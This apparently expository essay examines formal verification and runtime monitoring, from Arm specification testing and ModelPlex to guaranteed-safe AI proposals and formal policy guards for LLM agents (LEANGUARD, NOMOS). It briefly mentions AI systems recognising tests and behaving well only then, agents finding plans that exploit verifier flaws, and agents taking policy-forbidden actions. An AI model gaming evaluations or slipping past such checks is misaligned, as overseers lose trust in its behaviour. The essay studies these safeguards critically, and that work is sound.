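- The team ran random sequences of instructions on both the specification and the simulator and compared the results. This revealed a mistake in an instruction that looks up who may access a memory location.
- The team recorded which lines of the specification the tests executed. One floating-point test never produced the result −0.0, so it left part of the rounding procedure unchecked.
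- The team traced how secret data could move between the secure and non-secure parts of a microcontroller. This exposed possible attacks that the architects had not considered, so the mistake was in the intention and not only in the way someone had written it down.
- A solver compared the specification with the designs of five processors. It found no errors in the published part, but it showed that the team had misunderstood a rule about instructions whose behaviour Arm leaves open. Ordinary tests had missed this because such instructions may do almost anything.

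Reid doesn't give the total number of errors. In the later *Who guards the guards?*, Reid (2017) wrote down the microcontroller specification's security guarantees as higher-level properties that processor designers could review without being experts in formal verification. Checking the specification against these properties revealed twelve more bugs, two of which affected security, even though the specification had already been tested extensively.

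Most of this work compared the specification with simulators, test programs and chip designs, not directly with finished chips. Fox and Myreen had earlier run 281,307 tests of a formal model of an older Arm architecture and compared it with three real processors, but their model covered only the instructions available to ordinary programs.

Arm's architects could settle every disagreement because they decide what an Arm processor should do. Nobody has that authority over what ibuprofen does to a patient on warfarin, so a pharmacy that finds a disagreement may have to wait for medical research to settle it.

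### A proved model as a runtime check

A runtime monitor is a program that checks, while a system runs, whether observed events still fit the model used in the proof. It can detect faults that a test before deployment can't, such as a valve that jams a year later. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) show how to derive a monitor from the model itself.

One example is a tank that must never overflow. The water level is x and the maximum is m. At least once every ε seconds, a controller measures the level and sets the flow f, which is negative when water drains out. The model allows any flow from −1 to (m − x)/ε litres per second and assumes that the level then changes at exactly that rate. The proof shows that if the level starts between 0 and m, it always stays there.

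An alarm that goes off when x exceeds m would be useless, because the tank has already overflowed. ModelPlex instead checks whether the model allows the step from each reading to the next. A theorem prover starts with the statement "some run of the model leads from the old state to the new one" and simplifies it, by proof, to ordinary arithmetic. If x₀ and x₁ are the old and new levels and t is the time between them, the result is:

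- −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x₀)/ε
- x₁ = x₀ + f × t
- x₀ ≥ 0, x₁ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t ≤ ε

The proof is done in advance, so the monitor only has to insert the measured values into the conditions. If the conditions hold at every step, the proof covers the observed run, and the level is safe. Even the highest flow for the longest time raises the level only to x₁ = x₀ + (m − x₀) = m.

Take a 10-litre tank with a level of 9 litres and a controller that runs every 2 seconds. The highest permitted flow is 0.5 litres per second. If the controller chooses that flow and the gauge reads 9.6 two seconds later instead of 10, nothing has spilled, but the tank may have a leak and the proof no longer applies. (A practical monitor has to allow some slack, or every ripple would set it off.)

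If the gauge reads 10.2, the alarm comes too late. ModelPlex can also check each command before the valve carries it out, assuming that the real flow differs from the intended one by no more than a known amount. If that amount is 0.1 litres per second, this check rejects any command for a flow above 0.4.

When a check fails, a fallback takes over, for example by closing the inlet. It has to act early enough and keep the tank safe whatever state the tank might be in at that point, even though the system may no longer follow the model. Mitsch and Platzer can guarantee this only if the system's deviation from the model has a known limit. If the inlet valve has jammed open, a command to close it has no effect.

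The monitor also depends on its sensors. If the gauge always reads one litre too low, the differences between readings are still correct, so every step passes the check while the real level rises to 11 litres in a 10-litre tank. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors reveal only part of their state, but any monitor needs a premise about how its readings relate to the real state.

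The pharmacy's cabinet could have a monitor of this kind if it stood on a scale. In the model, each release removes one package, so the reading on the scale should drop by the weight of one package. If two drop out together, the monitor detects it, and the fallback can keep an outer hatch locked until a pharmacist arrives. Without the hatch, the patient might already have left with both. The monitor could also catch the power failure that reset R from 40 to 0, because neither an approval nor a release has that effect, but only if it had saved the old value somewhere that survives a power failure.

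*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying, for each condition a monitor checks, the required response, its deadline and who is responsible for it. It also lists ways monitors fail, such as outdated information, wrong thresholds and too many alerts. According to *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), nobody has verified most of the monitoring tools now in use.

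Some requirements cannot be settled by observation. If the specification requires that every approved package eventually comes out, no delay can prove a violation, because the package might still come out later. A monitor can then only return "unknown".

### Betting against the model

A monitor like ModelPlex's can't test the premise that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. Some patients would bleed anyway, so one patient who bleeds doesn't contradict it. The premise does imply something about how often bleeding occurs, so testing it requires evidence from many patients.

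Ordinary statistical tests are awkward for repeated checks. Suppose a test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and the pharmacy repeats it every month with new data. Over three years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 84 percent.

*Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that continuously scores how well a verified probabilistic model predicts a system's next state. The score has a margin of error that holds at all times with high probability, so people can check it as often as they like. The method assumes that the monitor can observe the system's complete state.

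*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that limits the chance of a false alarm over an entire run, however long it lasts. The monitor starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets against the model, using only bets that would not gain money on average if the model were right. If the model is right, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, so raising the alarm at 20 units limits the chance of ever raising a false one to 5 percent.

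In their example, an agent moves along a row of cells, and the model gives each move a probability of success between 0.65 and 0.85. A bet on a move to the right multiplies the money by 1.1 if the move succeeds and by 0.4 if it fails. The bet is fair under the model, because even at a probability of 0.85 it multiplies the money by only 0.995 on average. But a wind that the model leaves out raises the true probability to 0.95. Repeating the bet then typically brings the money to 20 units after about 67 moves to the right.

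The same wind lowers the probability for moves to the left to 0.55. If the agent moves in both directions equally often, its moves succeed 75 percent of the time, as they would without the wind. A monitor that averages all moves into one score can therefore miss the error. Kurečka and colleagues point out this weakness in monitors like the one by Henzinger and colleagues. Their own monitors can also use other features, such as the agent's position. In experiments with 925 monitoring tasks in 23 environments, these monitors detected errors faster than earlier ones, and the additional features greatly reduced the number of undetected errors.

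The limit applies only to false alarms, so the absence of an alarm does not prove that the model is right. Detection can also be slow when the harm is rare. Suppose the pharmacy's model predicts that at most 1 percent of a group of patients will bleed within a year, but the true figure is 1.8 percent. Even with the best possible bet, the monitor would typically need results from about 1,150 patients before it raised the alarm, and about 21 of them would have bled.

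## The dispute over proofs about the physical world

Tests and monitors can support a premise about the world, but they can't prove it. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer concluded that no proof can guarantee what a physical computer will do, and many computer scientists were outraged. The dispute has returned with AI, because some researchers want developers to prove that a powerful AI system is safe before letting it act in the world.

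### Fetzer's argument

The idea of proving programs correct is almost as old as the computer. *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989) traces it to Alan Turing, in 1948, and John von Neumann, who each showed how to prove a small program correct.

In 1969 Tony Hoare, one of the founders of the field, called programming "an exact science" (quoted in William Rapaport's reading list *Can Programs Be Verified?*, 2012). He reasoned that people can in principle work out everything a program will do in a given environment from its text, by deduction alone.

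Fetzer's article *Program verification* attacks this idea. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People verify a program in order to guarantee what a computer will do when it runs the program.
2. Deduction can give certainty about an algorithm, because an algorithm is an abstract structure whose properties follow from its definition.
3. A program in a computer is a cause of physical events. People can learn what such causes do only from experience, which never gives certainty.
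4. So no proof can guarantee what a computer will do.

Fetzer thinks the opposite view seems plausible only because the word "program" has two meanings. In the proof about the pharmacy's cabinet, the program is a set of rules for changing two numbers, R and A, while in the cabinet itself it is a pattern of electric charges that makes a motor turn. The proof shows that R never exceeds A under those rules, but a cabinet with a damaged chip might not follow them.

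In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the logician Jon Barwise reports that three of Fetzer's critics also attributed to him the conclusion that people gain little and may lose much by trying to guarantee that programs are reliable. Fetzer accepted their summary of his position as long as step 1 describes what supporters of verification believe.

Many verification researchers denied that a proof provides an absolute guarantee. In the letter *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), Mark Ardis, Victor Basili and eight other researchers complained that Fetzer had misrepresented their goals, since verification was never meant to provide one. That was probably true of the ten who signed, but Hoare's sentence reads like a promise of certainty, as does Necula's later claim that a host can determine "with certainty" that a program from an untrusted source is safe.

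### Readers and models

DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis had attacked program verification in 1979 for a different reason. They argued that mathematicians rely on a social process of reading and criticizing proofs, and that proofs about programs are too numerous, long and boring to go through it. They concluded that such a proof can't make people much more confident that a program is correct.

Fetzer replied that they had confused proofs with sketches of proofs. For him, a proof is a sequence of formulas, each either given or derived from earlier ones by a rule. He thought mathematicians' discussions only help establish whether the sketch in a journal could be expanded into such a sequence.

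A kernel checks exactly these sequences, and it checks the millionth step as reliably as the first, so machine-checked proof has answered much of the 1979 objection. But people still have to read the theorem and its definitions, and they may not do so. For example, no expert had checked the laboratory's own definition of NP.

Peter Ladkin, who works on the safety of computer systems, also thinks part of the 1979 article holds up. In *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list, Ladkin (2019) calls the article's account of how mathematicians' proofs differ from proofs about programs "pretty accurate". He adds that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport noticed the same difference a few years later but drew a different conclusion from it.

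Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) raises a problem that better checking can't solve. It begins with a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon. The officers who assessed the threat doubted the report, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

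Smith thinks a proof that the warning system was correct would not have prevented the alarm. The designers' model of what radar signals could mean did not include the moon. A proof could have shown that the program met its specification, but the designers would have written that specification from the same model.

Every model leaves things out, and Smith considers this necessary because nobody can think about everything at once. For example, traffic lights often detect vehicles by their metal, and a bicycle may contain too little metal to change the light. But the qualification problem arises here too, because a computer that changes a light or launches a missile acts on the real world, including the parts its model leaves out.

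Smith points out that model theory, a branch of logic, deals with how descriptions relate to a model, and that nobody has a theory of how a model relates to the world.

He also describes a dilemma for designers. A system is easier to verify if it leaves no room for human decisions, because people can prove very little about human behaviour, but human judgement prevented a disaster in 1960.

### The reply from applied mathematics

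Barwise's main reply is that Fetzer's argument would count against all applied mathematics. Astronomers use mathematics to predict a satellite's orbit, although no theorem guarantees that the satellite will be where they expect. Their conclusions depend on the assumption that their equations fit the world, which they can't prove but often have good reason to believe. Barwise thinks proofs about programs deserve the same kind of trust.

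He considers the fit unusually good for computers themselves. Engineers build a chip's circuits to behave like the "and" and "or" of logic, so they know much more about why the model fits than a biologist knows about a model of a cell. Similarly, the critics whose summary Fetzer accepted say that denying any relation between a physical circuit and the logical function it implements would amount to denying that physical science is possible.

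The comparison with astronomy has a weakness. Barwise himself says that approximately true axioms lead to approximately true conclusions only if the world is "continuous enough". A small error in a satellite's speed usually puts it only slightly off course, but in the pharmacy a single missing entry changes the verdict from "refuse" to "dispense", which is not even approximately correct.

Barwise is much less optimistic about a computer's surroundings. Many bugs, he writes, are situations that a program's designers failed to anticipate rather than errors in the program. To prove that a whole system does its job, people also need a model of its users, including what they believe and want. He calls modelling the solar system "a piece of cake" by comparison.

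Barwise had quoted Hoare's sentence without the words "in any given environment", and a reader, Richard Dudley, objected. Barwise replied that "environment" could mean either the computer's physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them. If Hoare meant the physical surroundings, Fetzer is right and the sentence is false. If Hoare meant the model, the sentence can be true, but its usefulness depends on how accurate the model is.

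Ladkin rejects Fetzer's conclusion more directly, using a specification that is logically equivalent to "true", so any behaviour satisfies it. For the cabinet, this could be "the motor turns or it does not turn". A one-step proof shows that the real cabinet meets this specification, with no premise about motors. So Fetzer was wrong if he meant that nobody can prove anything about a physical machine. But the example works only because the specification excludes nothing. Proving that a machine won't do something it physically could do requires at least one premise about the machine, and that premise has to come from experience.

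Once both sides state their claims carefully, they disagree about little. Fetzer later wrote in an online discussion that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. Hoare had written in another passage that even a complete verification leaves confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". Both statements fit the view that a proof guarantees what a machine does only if certain premises about the machine are true.

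Fetzer's advice against trying to verify programs has held up less well. Testing with Csmith found no errors in CompCert's verified middle stages. That doesn't prove anything about the next run of CompCert, but engineers reasonably rely on this kind of evidence.

In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) says that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes all testing unnecessary. He prefers a critique that his colleague Avra Cohn published a year after Fetzer's, which objected to claims that exaggerated what people had verified. Her objection still applies, as the confusion over which parts of lean-zip were verified shows.

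### Guaranteed safe AI

The pharmacy's program has one narrow task, but an AI agent that can write software, order materials and talk to people affects far more, so a proof that it is safe needs a much larger model of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework for such proofs. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI. David Dalrymple worked at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which set up the Safeguarded AI programme to develop the approach.

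Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't provide enough assurance for an AI system that might cause a catastrophe. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A more capable system might also recognize when people are testing it and behave well only then.

Their framework has these parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world.
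- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or at least a limit on the probability of failure, showing how far the system meets the specification according to the world model.

A world model lets a specification cover outcomes. The pharmacy's specification currently covers only what the program releases. If a world model predicted how drugs affect patients, the specification could limit the probability that a patient bleeds.

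How much the model has to include depends on the task. For an AI system that translates programs from one language to another, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a world model that covers the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. For one that diagnoses diseases, they propose a model of the human body and the environmental factors that affect health.

They rank world models by how much safety each would provide:

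| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world remain implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody understands |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against models made by people |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they correctly simplify the basic laws of physics |
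| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

The ranking assumes that each approach succeeds, so a high level doesn't mean anyone knows how to reach it. Level 5 suits only requirements that need no facts about the world, such as Ladkin's. A system can combine levels, with a strict model of its own hardware and a looser one of the people around it.

Specifications have a similar scale from 0 to 7, where 7 would cover everything people might want in every situation. The scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10. Ordinary tests are near the bottom, and Level 9 requires a proved upper limit on the probability of failure. Level 10 also requires that people can read the proof, but Dalrymple and colleagues consider this unnecessary for formal proofs, because a program of a few hundred lines can check them.

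A high score on one scale doesn't make up for a low score on another. For example, a Level 9 verifier with a Level 1 world model would produce a rigorous proof about a simulator that nobody understands.

One could instead understand the AI system itself and prove that its decisions are safe. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this might work, but they suspect that a world model will often be simpler than the AI system. The rules of chess, for example, fit on a page, but a program that plays chess well is much more complicated.

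### A stronger claim and its critics

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also contributed to the framework, had gone further in 2023. The title of their paper calls provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything people can. They want proofs to cover hardware as well as software, because attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of chips. Sensors, memory and processors would each come with a proof based on physics, and engineers would build larger systems from these parts.

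The proposal, as Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, includes some fairly modest devices, such as a chip that erases its secret keys if anyone tampers with it, or a DNA synthesizer that provably can't produce certain pathogens.

Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules for deriving what happens to a human body or a society. He added that even complete rules wouldn't be enough, because a prediction also needs initial conditions, and nobody can measure the state of every cell in a patient. Zac Hatfield-Dodds emphasizes the gaps between the property people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. In the pharmacy, the desired property is that the patient doesn't bleed, the specification is a formula about listed interactions, the implementation is a program, and the reality is a cabinet with a motor.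 A proof shows only that a model of the program satisfies the formula.

Omohundro answers that physicists do know the relevant laws. He cites the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together describe everything in ordinary human experience. Engineers have simpler models of fluids, materials and circuits, which they ground in these laws and in experiments.

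Even if Carroll is right, the laws of physics provide little of the information that a proof about the pharmacy needs. No law of physics implies that a particular patient takes warfarin. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells that physics alone doesn't determine. People would have to infer those facts from data, and the inferences would be uncertain. The calculations needed to get from physics to predictions would also be enormous. One critic of Omohundro's argument doubts that anyone who knew only quantum field theory, and had never seen ice, could predict how water freezes under pressure.

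Omohundro's other answer is stronger. Engineers don't need a method that verifies every program, because they can design systems to be easy to verify, as Kang and Kim also recommend. The microkernel seL4 shows that this works for software. Engineers who take this approach need to know only about the system they are designing and the attackers it has to resist. Omohundro says his main concern is protecting infrastructure from AI systems.

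Machine-checked proof doesn't work nearly as well for showing that an AI agent harms nothing outside itself. One programmer gives the example of a program that sends ordinary requests over the internet. A certain sequence of those requests might trigger a bug in some unknown database server. Proving that the program will never do this would require a description of every server it could reach, including bugs that nobody has discovered.

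Engineers could prove that the DNA synthesizer never produces a sequence on a given list, but the proof would not show that the list includes every dangerous sequence. Biologists would have to determine that, just as pharmacologists have to determine whether the list of drug interactions is complete.

### What the framework's replies assume

Dalrymple and colleagues don't claim that anyone can model the world exactly. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system stays safe for n steps if the model is right. Then:

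P(safe for n steps) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

For 10,000 steps and an ε of one in ten thousand, this gives about 0.37. To reach 0.99, ε would have to be about one in a million. By the 3/n rule, it would take about three million independent steps without an error to support an ε that small.

Those steps would also have to resemble the ones the agent will take. An agent that searches for plans the verifier accepts may find situations where the model is wrong, much as AI systems have found flaws in kernels. The error rate in those situations could be far higher than in the test.

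A conservative model doesn't need exact probabilities because it allows for more behaviour than people expect. Suppose the pharmacy assumes that each command to the cabinet's motor may release either one or two packages. The program can count every command as two releases and refuse any command that would bring its count above A. The number of packages that leave the cabinet then can't exceed the number of approvals, even if packages sometimes stick together.

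After 40 approvals the program sends only 20 commands, so on a normal day half of the approved packages stay in the cabinet. If a scale counts the packages that actually leave, the program can correct its count after each command, and only the last package has to wait. But the proof then also depends on the premise that the scale is right, and still depends on the premise that three packages never drop out at once.

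Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human behaviour as a set of possible actions, so the verifier has to show that the system is safe whichever of them people choose. If the set includes swallowing a full pack of tablets at once, a pharmacy can hardly prove that any sale is safe, but excluding that action requires knowing that patients won't do it.

Monitoring can reveal that the model no longer fits reality. Dalrymple and colleagues want a trustworthy backup to take over when this happens, because switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. As with ModelPlex, this requires sensors that detect the problem in time and a backup that works even though the model has failed. The developers could also approve an AI system for a limited period and shut it down unless they can verify it again. The model then has to predict less of the future, but only if the system's actions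 have no harmful effects later. For example, a patient who has taken a pack of ibuprofen home still has it after the program shuts down.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can threaten humanity only if it can make complicated plans that work reliably, and that this suggests sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This doesn't quite follow, because causing harm takes only one plan that works, whereas a proof of safety has to cover every plan the system might carry out.

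Their most convincing reply is close to Barwise's. Every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes many of them explicit, so that regulators and other outsiders can challenge them. This is a good reason to write world models, but it doesn't make the assumptions true, and a model still leaves out whatever its writers failed to think of. Kang and Kim's schema has the same limitation.

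Since 2024, the verifier has become the easiest part to imagine building. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI systems to prove theorems as well as people with doctorates by 2026, and he thought many uses in safety would follow. Proofs have since become much easier to produce, as lean-zip and OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts show. But a better prover still can't derive facts about the human body that don't follow from its premises, so the world model becomes the main obstacle.

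### A claim of impossibility

Gumbau Mezquita's June 2026 preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, challenges the verifier instead. It argues that nobody can build an AI system that is both truly general and certifiably safe, because the laws of computation rule it out. The theorems behind this claim are well established, but they prove something weaker.

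Much depends on the definitions. An "alignment property" is any set P of some, but not all, computable functions. A "universal alignment verifier" is a single algorithm that correctly decides, for any program, whether the function that program computes is in P. An AGI is a system that can express every computable function and ordinary arithmetic.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, implies that no universal verifier exists. The usual proof shows that such a verifier could solve the halting problem:

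1. Take a program that never gives an answer, and suppose that its function is outside P. (If it is inside, a similar argument works.) Let S be a program whose function is in P.
2. To find out whether some program M halts on an input w, write a new program T. It first runs M on w, ignores the result, and then does whatever S does.
3. If M halts, T computes the same function as S, so it is in P. If M doesn't halt, T never gives an answer, so it is outside P.
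4. The verifier's verdict on T would therefore reveal whether M halts, which no algorithm can determine for every program.

The theorem, like Kang and Kim's similar result, still allows people to prove that a particular program is safe. Proof-carrying code avoids the problem by rejecting every program without a valid proof, even if the program is safe. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no verifier can be infallible, complete and fast, and people who want safety can give up completeness.

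Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that a safe system may have no proof of safety from a given set of axioms. Its developers would then have to change its design or find further axioms they trust.

Real computers are finite. Gumbau Mezquita discusses a proposal by Melo and colleagues to avoid these results by restricting AGI to finite machines that always halt. He answers with Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950, which implies that no algorithm can list exactly the statements that are true in all finite structures. But he concedes that an algorithm can check whether a statement is true in a given finite structure, although this may take impractically long. A company that wants to deploy one computer system doesn't need a method that works for all finite machines.

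The preprint's abstract also states that a safety certificate for an AI system that rewrites itself can last only if the system's behaviour has stopped changing. This is false as a claim about every possible system. For example, a program might be able to replace its inner workings with any other program, but always output twice the whole number they produce. Its behaviour can keep changing without limit. As long as no modification can remove the doubling step, a short proof shows that no version will ever output an odd number.

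Gumbau Mezquita discusses such protective layers, along with proof-carrying code. He describes them as sacrifices because they limit how a system may change, how quickly people can verify it, or how exact the guarantee is. This is fair, since the doubling step does restrict the program. But safety engineering consists largely of such restrictions, and "impossible" is a misleading word for their drawbacks.

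Another argument in the preprint is that an AGI supervising another AGI needs a supervisor too, which must also be an AGI, and so on without end. This assumes that the supervisor has to work out for itself whether the other system is safe. If the supervised system has to supply a proof, a small kernel can check it, however intelligent the system is.

The definitions also leave out the problem that Fetzer and Smith raised. An alignment property is a set of functions from inputs to outputs, so all these theorems concern programs as abstract objects, the only area where Fetzer thought deduction could give certainty. Even deciding every such property would not establish whether ibuprofen is safe for a patient on warfarin.

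## Rule checkers in use, and what may be claimed for them

Companies and researchers already use formal checkers with language models, for jobs much narrower than keeping an AI agent from harming the world. A typical checker compares a model's answer or proposed action with written rules, such as an airline's terms for cancelling a flight. Three 2026 papers on formal checks of this kind have "verified" in their titles, but the word means something different in each.

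### An answer about parental leave

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which companies can use to check what their chatbots tell customers or staff. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains the service with an example about parental leave.

The company first uploads a document, such as its staff handbook. Language models extract rules and variables from the text and write them in a format that a solver can read. In the example, a full-time employee who has worked there for more than 12 months is eligible for leave:

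isFullTime ∧ tenureMonths > 12 → eligibleForParentalLeave

The service also produces a report that links each rule to the sentences it came from. It gives an accuracy score, for how faithfully the rules represent the document, and a coverage score, for how much of the document they include. A handbook that omits adoptive parents could still receive a perfect coverage score, because the score compares the rules only with the handbook.

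Suppose an employee writes that she works full-time, has been there for 18 months and wants to know whether she can take parental leave. The chatbot tells her that she is eligible. The service checks this answer as follows:

1. Several language models independently translate the exchange into logic. The premises are isFullTime = true and tenureMonths = 18, and the claim is eligibleForParentalLeave = true.
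2. The service compares the translations. The share of models that agree is the confidence score, and the company sets the minimum it will accept.
3. A solver compares the claim with the premises and the rules. Since 18 is more than 12, the rule implies the claim, and the verdict is VALID.

There are seven possible verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | The rules and premises imply the claim | The answer above |
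| INVALID | The claim contradicts the rules and premises | The chatbot tells the same employee that she is not eligible |
| SATISFIABLE | The claim could be true or false | The employee didn't mention how long she has worked there |
| IMPOSSIBLE | The premises contradict one another or the rules | The employee writes that she works full-time and also part-time |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | Too few models agree on a translation | "2 years" becomes 24 months in some translations and 2 in others |
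| TOO_COMPLEX | The input is too long or complicated | The answer involves a formula with exponents |
| NO_TRANSLATIONS | Some or all of the text matches no variable | The answer is about the dress code |

The service needs a separate verdict for contradictory premises because anything follows from them.

SATISFIABLE is the easiest verdict to misread. Suppose the chatbot tells a part-time employee that she is eligible. Whoever wrote the handbook probably meant that she isn't, but the rule specifies only who is eligible, so the answer doesn't contradict it. The verdict is SATISFIABLE, and it would be INVALID only if the company added a rule that nobody else is eligible. The pharmacy's program has this kind of closed-world assumption built in. Amazon's approach is safer, provided the company treats SATISFIABLE as "unknown". AWS recommends adding the missing conditions to the answer, asking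 the user about them, or showing the answer with a caveat.

The checks never block an answer. They return their findings, and the company's own software has to decide what to do with them.

AWS acknowledges that the translation into logic may contain errors. Agreement between models does not guarantee a correct translation. If every model translated "2 years" as 2 months, the confidence score would still be a perfect 1.0. AWS therefore advises companies to describe each variable in detail, including how to convert years to months.

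The verdict also applies only to the parts of a text that the models could translate. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims that they can submit homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the claim might be judged VALID. The checks also work only in English and can't detect that an answer is off-topic.

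Amazon advertises a verification accuracy of "up to 99%", but the two documentation pages don't include this figure or explain how it was measured. If it is the share of verdicts that are right, it depends heavily on the answers in the test. When a chatbot is right 99 percent of the time, a checker that approves everything is also 99 percent accurate. "Up to" also suggests a best result, which a company using the checker on its own handbook can't expect. A more useful figure would be the share of answers marked VALID that are wrong. A company can estimate this by having its staff review a random sample of those answers. If they find no mistakes, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit on that share.

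### Checking actions before they happen

A chatbot's wrong answer may mislead someone, but an agent that can use software tools may send a refund or cancel a flight by mistake. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe a program that intercepts each action an agent proposes and compares it with a policy written in Lean. It allows an action only if all of these conditions hold:

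- at least one rule permits the action
- the action meets every requirement that applies to it
- no rule forbids it
- no error occurs while the program evaluates the rules

The last condition means that missing data leads to a refusal. If a patient's record had no allergy field, a pharmacy using LEANGUARD would refuse the sale instead of assuming that the patient had no allergies. But the condition wouldn't catch the error if ibuprofen were missing from the interaction list, because the list would still be well-formed.

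A language model drafted the rules for customer service in retail, airlines and telecoms from written policies, and people then corrected them by hand. The corrected set has 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean. The rules can refer to earlier events, for example by requiring the agent to look up an order before changing it.

The proofs show that the program's decisions always match a separate mathematical definition of what its policy language means. Lean checks the proofs once, when someone builds the policy, so the agent doesn't have to wait for a proof before each action. The proofs don't show that the 45 rules match the written policies. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge this and say they also assume that the program receives accurate data about the company's systems and that every action with consequences goes through it.

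The program takes its evidence from the company's database, its own log of earlier events, and confirmations that customers give on a separate screen. It does not accept the agent's statement that a customer has agreed. In the experiments, another language model simulated the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded consent incorrectly.

Five language models each worked through 278 customer-service tasks. Without LEANGUARD, they carried out at least 33 actions that the Lean policy forbids. With it they carried out none, by design, because the program executes only actions that LEANGUARD allows. The models completed 72.7 percent of the tasks without LEANGUARD, 70.9 percent when its refusals included an explanation, and 68.9 percent when they did not. The difference between the first two rates could be due to chance.

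An AI judge applied a harder test by checking the conversations against the policies as originally written. It found violations in 9.7 percent of conversations without LEANGUARD and 6.5 percent with LEANGUARD and its explanations. Some of the violations flagged with LEANGUARD in use were false, because the judge didn't have all the facts the program used. But 34 of the 97 flagged actions involved behaviour for which the Lean policy had no rule, such as transferring a customer to a human agent too early.

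Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, leave more of the work to a language model. Their employer, Corners, owns the program and has not released it. People first prepare a vocabulary of conditions, such as "the user has confirmed", and write code to evaluate them. The model then reads the written policy five times, each time linking its sentences to conditions and actions, and the program keeps the links that most readings agree on. When applying the rules, the program relies on the customer's messages and on results from the company's systems, and ignores the agent's claims.

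"Verified" in the title of the NOMOS paper means that the rules passed a series of simple structural checks. NOMOS does not prove theorems. The checks are still useful, and they found structural defects in 29 of 79 candidate rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for a shop. One rule, for example, required customers to identify themselves before the agent did anything, including the two look-ups that identify customers, so no conversation could have got past the first step. In a separate experiment without checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not have worked.

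A rule can pass all the checks and still mean the opposite of what its author intended. A telecom policy required agents to make sure that a bill was overdue before asking for payment. The model turned this into a ban on asking for payment while a bill is overdue. Yu and colleagues detect such mistakes by applying the rules to recordings of earlier conversations. This rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful conversations.

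The researchers wrote a separate set of rules by hand to measure the effect of the finished ones. For the airline, 66.3 percent of the changes an unguarded agent made to bookings and the like violated the hand-written rules, compared with 2.6 percent under NOMOS. The agent also made only a third as many changes with NOMOS. For the shop, the violation rate fell from 30.8 to 6.9 percent.

The shop's result initially looked better, at 3.3 percent. Then an audit found that the hand-written rules didn't fully test two parts of the policy, on where refunds may go and on exchanging an item for itself. NOMOS had no rules for these parts either. After the researchers repaired the hand-written rules, those two parts accounted for 21 of the 40 remaining violations.

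The two sets also shared a mistake in the other direction. The airline's policy forbids changing the flights on a basic economy booking but allows a passenger to upgrade the cabin on the same flights. Both sets refused such upgrades. The hand-written rules agreed with all 228 of NOMOS's refusals, including the wrong ones, and the researchers discovered the mistake only when an AI judge checked a sample of refusals against the full policy. As with Knight and Leveson's programs, the two sets shared errors, so their agreement was weaker evidence of correctness than it seemed.

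### A proved score for a patent

In both customer-service systems, most premises about a particular case come from a database, but in Koomullil's *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026), they come from judgements. A patent claim consists of several elements, and a product infringes the claim only if it has all of them. Koomullil's pipeline uses machine learning to score, from 0 to 1, how well a product matches each element. Lean then certifies the calculation of an overall percentage from these scores.

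One example uses three elements of a claim about computer memory: a circuit board, memory chips mounted on the board, and the organization of the chips into groups. Their scores are 0.90, 0.87 and 0.82, and their weights are 0.3, 1 and 2. The weighted average is:

(0.3 × 0.90 + 1 × 0.87 + 2 × 0.82) / 3.3 ≈ 84.2%

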